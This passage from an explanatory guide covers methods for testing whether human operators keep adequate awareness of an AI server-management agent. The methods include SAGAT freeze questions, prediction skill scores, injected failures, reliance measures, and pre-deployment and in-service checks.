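SPAM detected the expected differences in 64 per cent of studies, well below SAGAT's rate. Its scores also vary with workload, and operators can put off answering until they are less busy, so the tester may miss the moments when they know least. SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, whereas none of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT.

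Asking operators a question can also lead them to correct the mistake the tester is looking for. If someone had asked the pilots of Asiana flight 214 which mode the autothrottle was in, they would have looked at the screen and read HOLD. If the screen had been hidden, the trainee would probably have answered wrong, but he might then have checked the mode as soon as the screen came back. Testers who want to know whether operators notice a failure should therefore not ask about it in the same run.

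Durso and colleagues also found a reason to score questions about the present and the future separately. Controllers who did better on questions about the future had fewer tasks left at the end of a run, but those who did better on questions about the present had more. They suggest that a controller can focus on the present at the expense of what comes next. The evidence is weak, because the study had only 12 participants and used a lenient statistical threshold.

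### Asking operators to rate themselves

The easiest method is to ask operators how aware they were. The best-known questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). In the version Durso and colleagues used, controllers marked a point on each of four lines to show how much attention the situation demanded, how much they had available, how well they understood what was going on, and how aware they were overall.

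Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. SART scores do vary with people's confidence and workload, according to Moens and colleagues, and people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness higher. The trainee on flight 214 believed the autothrottle was controlling the plane's speed, so he would probably have rated his awareness highly.

Confidence is still worth recording alongside a real answer, because an operator who is certain of a wrong answer won't check it, while an unsure one probably will. The tester can ask how sure the operator is after each SAGAT question and count the confident wrong answers separately.

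### Writing questions about an AI agent

SAGAT has no standard questions, so its validity depends on how well testers write their own. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* summarises Endsley's advice that each question should be relevant, clear and objective, with an answer that is plainly right or wrong. "Is the agent behaving normally?", for example, is too subjective to score.

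Suppose the tester freezes a simulated shift with the server agent at 12:35. Five questions could be:

| Topic | Question | Level | Source of the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present goal | What must the agent finish by 6 p.m., and which servers must it leave alone? | 1 | Instructions and notes in force |
| What it has changed | Which of these four accounts gained permissions since noon? | 1 | Log of the permission system |
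| What it is waiting for | Why has the agent not restarted order database 2? | 2 | The check that is blocking the restart |
| What it will do next | Which server will it restart next? | 3 | The rest of the run |
| When it would stop and ask | If the standby failed now, would the agent restart the database, skip it or ask you? | 3 | Copies of the run with the standby switched off |

None of the right answers comes from the agent's own account of itself, which may be wrong.

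The last two questions are harder to score because the agent may act differently each time. The tester can start ten copies of the agent from the frozen state. If nine ask the operator, "ask" is the right answer. If five ask and five restart the database, no answer is reliably right. The company has then learned that the agent is unpredictable in that state, but it can't use the question to judge what the operator knows.

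The tester can also freeze both operators' screens and ask each of them the same questions. Their answers about the agent's goal and how to stop it should match, so a difference reveals a gap in the team's awareness even if both are sure they're right.

### Scoring predictions

The National Academies list prediction tasks among the ways to measure a person's mental model of an AI system. In a prediction task, the tester stops a recording of the agent's work at many points and asks the operator what the agent did next. The share of correct answers means little by itself, because an agent that mostly does the same thing is easy to predict.

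Suppose she predicts 30 of 40 actions correctly, or 75 per cent. The agent's most common action is patching the next server on its list, and someone who always gave that answer would be right 24 times, or 60 per cent. Her skill above this baseline is

(0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

Her score is 37.5 per cent of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. A skill score of zero would mean she did no better than someone who always named the most common action, and a negative score would mean she did worse.

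If the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, nobody can reach a skill of 1. If the best possible predictor would be right 90 per cent of the time, the highest possible skill is (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.75, and her skill is half of that.

Forty predictions are also too few for a precise score. If they are independent, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 86 per cent, so her skill could be close to zero.

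Two operators with the same score may also know different things:

| | Routine actions predicted (of 24) | Unusual actions predicted (of 16) | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator A | 24 | 6 | 0.375 |
| Operator B | 18 | 12 | 0.375 |

Operator B foresees most of the unusual actions, which are more likely to need a person, but on six occasions she expects one and none happens. The company should report the two columns separately, and could give more weight to irreversible actions.

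### Injecting failures

An operator may answer every question correctly and still fail to notice when something goes wrong. To check for this, the tester causes a failure without warning and times the operator's response.

Durso and colleagues staged errors for their controllers to catch, following a suggestion by Sarter and Woods. People playing pilots repeated an instruction wrongly or didn't follow it, and a colleague entered a wrong route into the computer. Observers timed how long the controller took to correct each error. No error came within the first or last two minutes of a run, or within a minute of another error. The researchers still had to leave out one of the five errors in each run because of timing problems.

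For the server agent, the tester could make the standby database silently stop copying new orders. The tester would then record when the failure began, when the operator noticed it and when she had dealt with it. Suppose the failure begins at 12:20 and the agent is due to restart the main database at 12:40. An operator who notices after 15 minutes and needs another 10 to stop the restart safely would be five minutes too late, even though she noticed the failure before the restart.

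The main result should be the share of failures that operators corrected in time. The average correction time can mislead because it leaves out operators who never noticed the failure. If eight operators each correct a failure in five minutes and two never notice it, the average is still five minutes.

Small tests also leave a lot of doubt. If operators miss a share *p* of failures, the chance that they miss none in 30 independent trials is

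(1 − *p*)³⁰

If the true miss rate *p* is 9.5 per cent, the chance of no misses in 30 trials is 5 per cent. A perfect result in 30 trials is therefore consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. To bring that limit down to 1 per cent, the company would need about 300 trials without a miss.

Thirty trials are rarely independent, either. An operator who has just caught one planted failure will look out for the next, so only the first surprises her. A company with six operators therefore gets six surprise trials, and even if all six operators pass, the true miss rate could be as high as 39 per cent. Most companies can't show by testing that their operators will almost never miss a failure, so they also need a technical limit on the agent where a single miss would be a disaster.

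### Misleading signs

Companies often have other figures that seem to show good supervision and are easier to collect.

Trust ratings measure operators' attitudes toward a system. The National Academies found a growing number of competing trust scales, and researchers still had to establish their reliability and validity. Even a sound scale wouldn't show whether the trust was deserved, and the RoboLeader participants reported the least trust in the agent when they were using it best.

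Satisfaction questionnaires have a similar weakness because they measure how well people feel they understand the system. In Hase and Bansal's study, students did not predict a model's behavior better when they rated its explanations highly. High approval rates are also ambiguous, because operators approve more often both when the agent improves and when they stop reading the requests.

Good performance is the easiest of these signs to mistake for proof of awareness. While nothing fails, the results mainly reflect how good the agent is, and they would be the same if the operator weren't there. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance, which is too weak for a company to infer one from the other.

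### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance is another name for correct use: accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. The company has to measure the two separately, because a combined score can favour an operator who checks nothing. Suppose three operators each judge the same 100 proposed actions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong:

| | Operator X | Operator Y | Operator Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
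| Right actions accepted (of 90) | 90 | 81 | 75 |
| Wrong actions rejected (of 10) | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 89% | 77% |

Operator X approves every action and makes the most correct decisions. Operator Y rejects eight of the ten wrong actions but also rejects nine right ones. Operator Z has the same approval rate as Operator Y but barely distinguishes right actions from wrong ones, rejecting 17 per cent of the right actions and 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

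Whether Operator Y is better than Operator X depends on the consequences of their mistakes. If a needless rejection wastes five minutes and a wrong approval takes two hours to repair, Operator X's approvals lead to 20 hours of lost time, compared with 4 hours and 45 minutes for Operator Y's decisions.

The tester has to know which actions are wrong, so this test needs planted mistakes or a later check by someone else. Ten wrong actions also give only a rough estimate.

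### Attempts with language models

Researchers have begun to measure parts of this with language models. Hong and Roth ran a prediction test in their study of GPT-4, but it was not about an agent at work. Rismani and colleagues used a form of failure injection, planting mistakes in a writing assistant's suggestions. Neither study interrupted people during a long task to ask what an agent had changed or would do next.

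Richard and colleagues did not assess supervision in their review of military testing, but they name it as a priority for research. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* predicts that awareness will become harder to measure as people work in teams with AI, because testers will need more complex models than those for a single operator.

SAGAT's timing rules may also need to change. Freezes a few minutes apart suit a simulated flight, but an agent may work all night while its operator checks on it once an hour. A tester could freeze such a run just before and just after each check to find out how much the operator learns from it. SAGAT's record in other fields may not carry over to a test like this.

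### A test before deployment

The company can combine these measures in a copy of its systems. The table sets out one possible plan for the server agent.

| Part | What operators do | What the company records | What should delay deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Supervise the agent in several runs with random freezes | Right answers at each level; confident wrong answers | Anyone confidently wrong about a step that nobody can undo |
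| Predictions | Name the next action at 100 or more points in recorded runs | Skill above the baseline; unusual actions predicted | Skill near zero, or most unusual actions missed |
| Failures | Work ordinary shifts, a few of which contain a failure | Share corrected before harm occurs | A serious failure that someone corrects too late |
| Reliance | Accept or reject proposed actions, some of them wrong | Right ones accepted and wrong ones rejected, separately | More wrong actions accepted than the company can afford |

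The company should set the pass marks before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the operators achieve. It should test the people who will do the job, with the same display, number of agents and interruptions they will have at work. Most test shifts should contain no failure, since operators who expect one every time will watch more closely than they would in practice.

A comparison group without the agent is also useful. The National Academies warn that people working with an AI system can do worse than people working alone.

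Even a realistic copy leaves out some real conditions. The National Academies describe an AI system that detected a diabetic eye disease as well as specialists did in controlled tests but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, because of conditions its developers discovered only there. So after the simulated test, the retailer could run the agent on real servers for a few weeks, allowing it only to propose actions.

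If operators fail the test, more training is only one possible remedy. When they all get the same question wrong, the answer is probably hard to find on the display. When they know the answers but correct failures too late, they may be supervising too many agents, or the agent may need to wait longer before it acts.

### Checks in service

Operators' knowledge can fade after deployment, so the company needs smaller checks during normal work. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military exercise in which a short SAGAT questionnaire appeared on staff officers' screens twice a day, at times fixed in advance. Random times would be better for a company, because people who expect a quiz can read up beforehand.

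An operator can often pause an agent between two actions to answer questions without causing harm, which isn't possible with an aircraft in flight. When she can't pause it safely, the questions can appear while the work continues and the displays stay on, as in the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). Three questions a week would take her very little time. The company should use the answers to improve the display and the training, not to grade operators, because they would then study for the questions.

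The company can also plant a wrong request among the real ones and have software block it if the operator approves. A colleague can recheck a random sample of approved actions to estimate how many wrong ones get through. Operators should record every rejection and the reason for it. The National Academies also recommend a shared record of anything unusual or unexpected that an AI system does. An entry such as "I didn't know it could do that" is direct evidence of a gap in someone's mental model.

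Any of the following should trigger a retest:

- a new model version, or a change to the agent's instructions, tools or permissions
- a new display, or more agents for each operator
- new surroundings, such as a type of server the agent has not handled before
- a missed planted failure, or the same surprise recorded by several operators
- the expiry date of the last test

The test evidence has an expiry date because memory can change an agent's behaviour without any update. Richard and colleagues point out that testers usually repeat their tests when a developer announces a new version, so they would miss such a change. They suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires and making someone responsible for them.

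The National Academies call for tests with users before every software update, especially one that changes what the system displays or how it behaves. They also want retests after any "meaningful" change, but do not define the term. The company can do so by specifying which parts of the test to repeat after each kind of change. For example, operators would repeat the freeze questions after a new display and the whole test after a new model version, because any part of the agent's behaviour may have changed.
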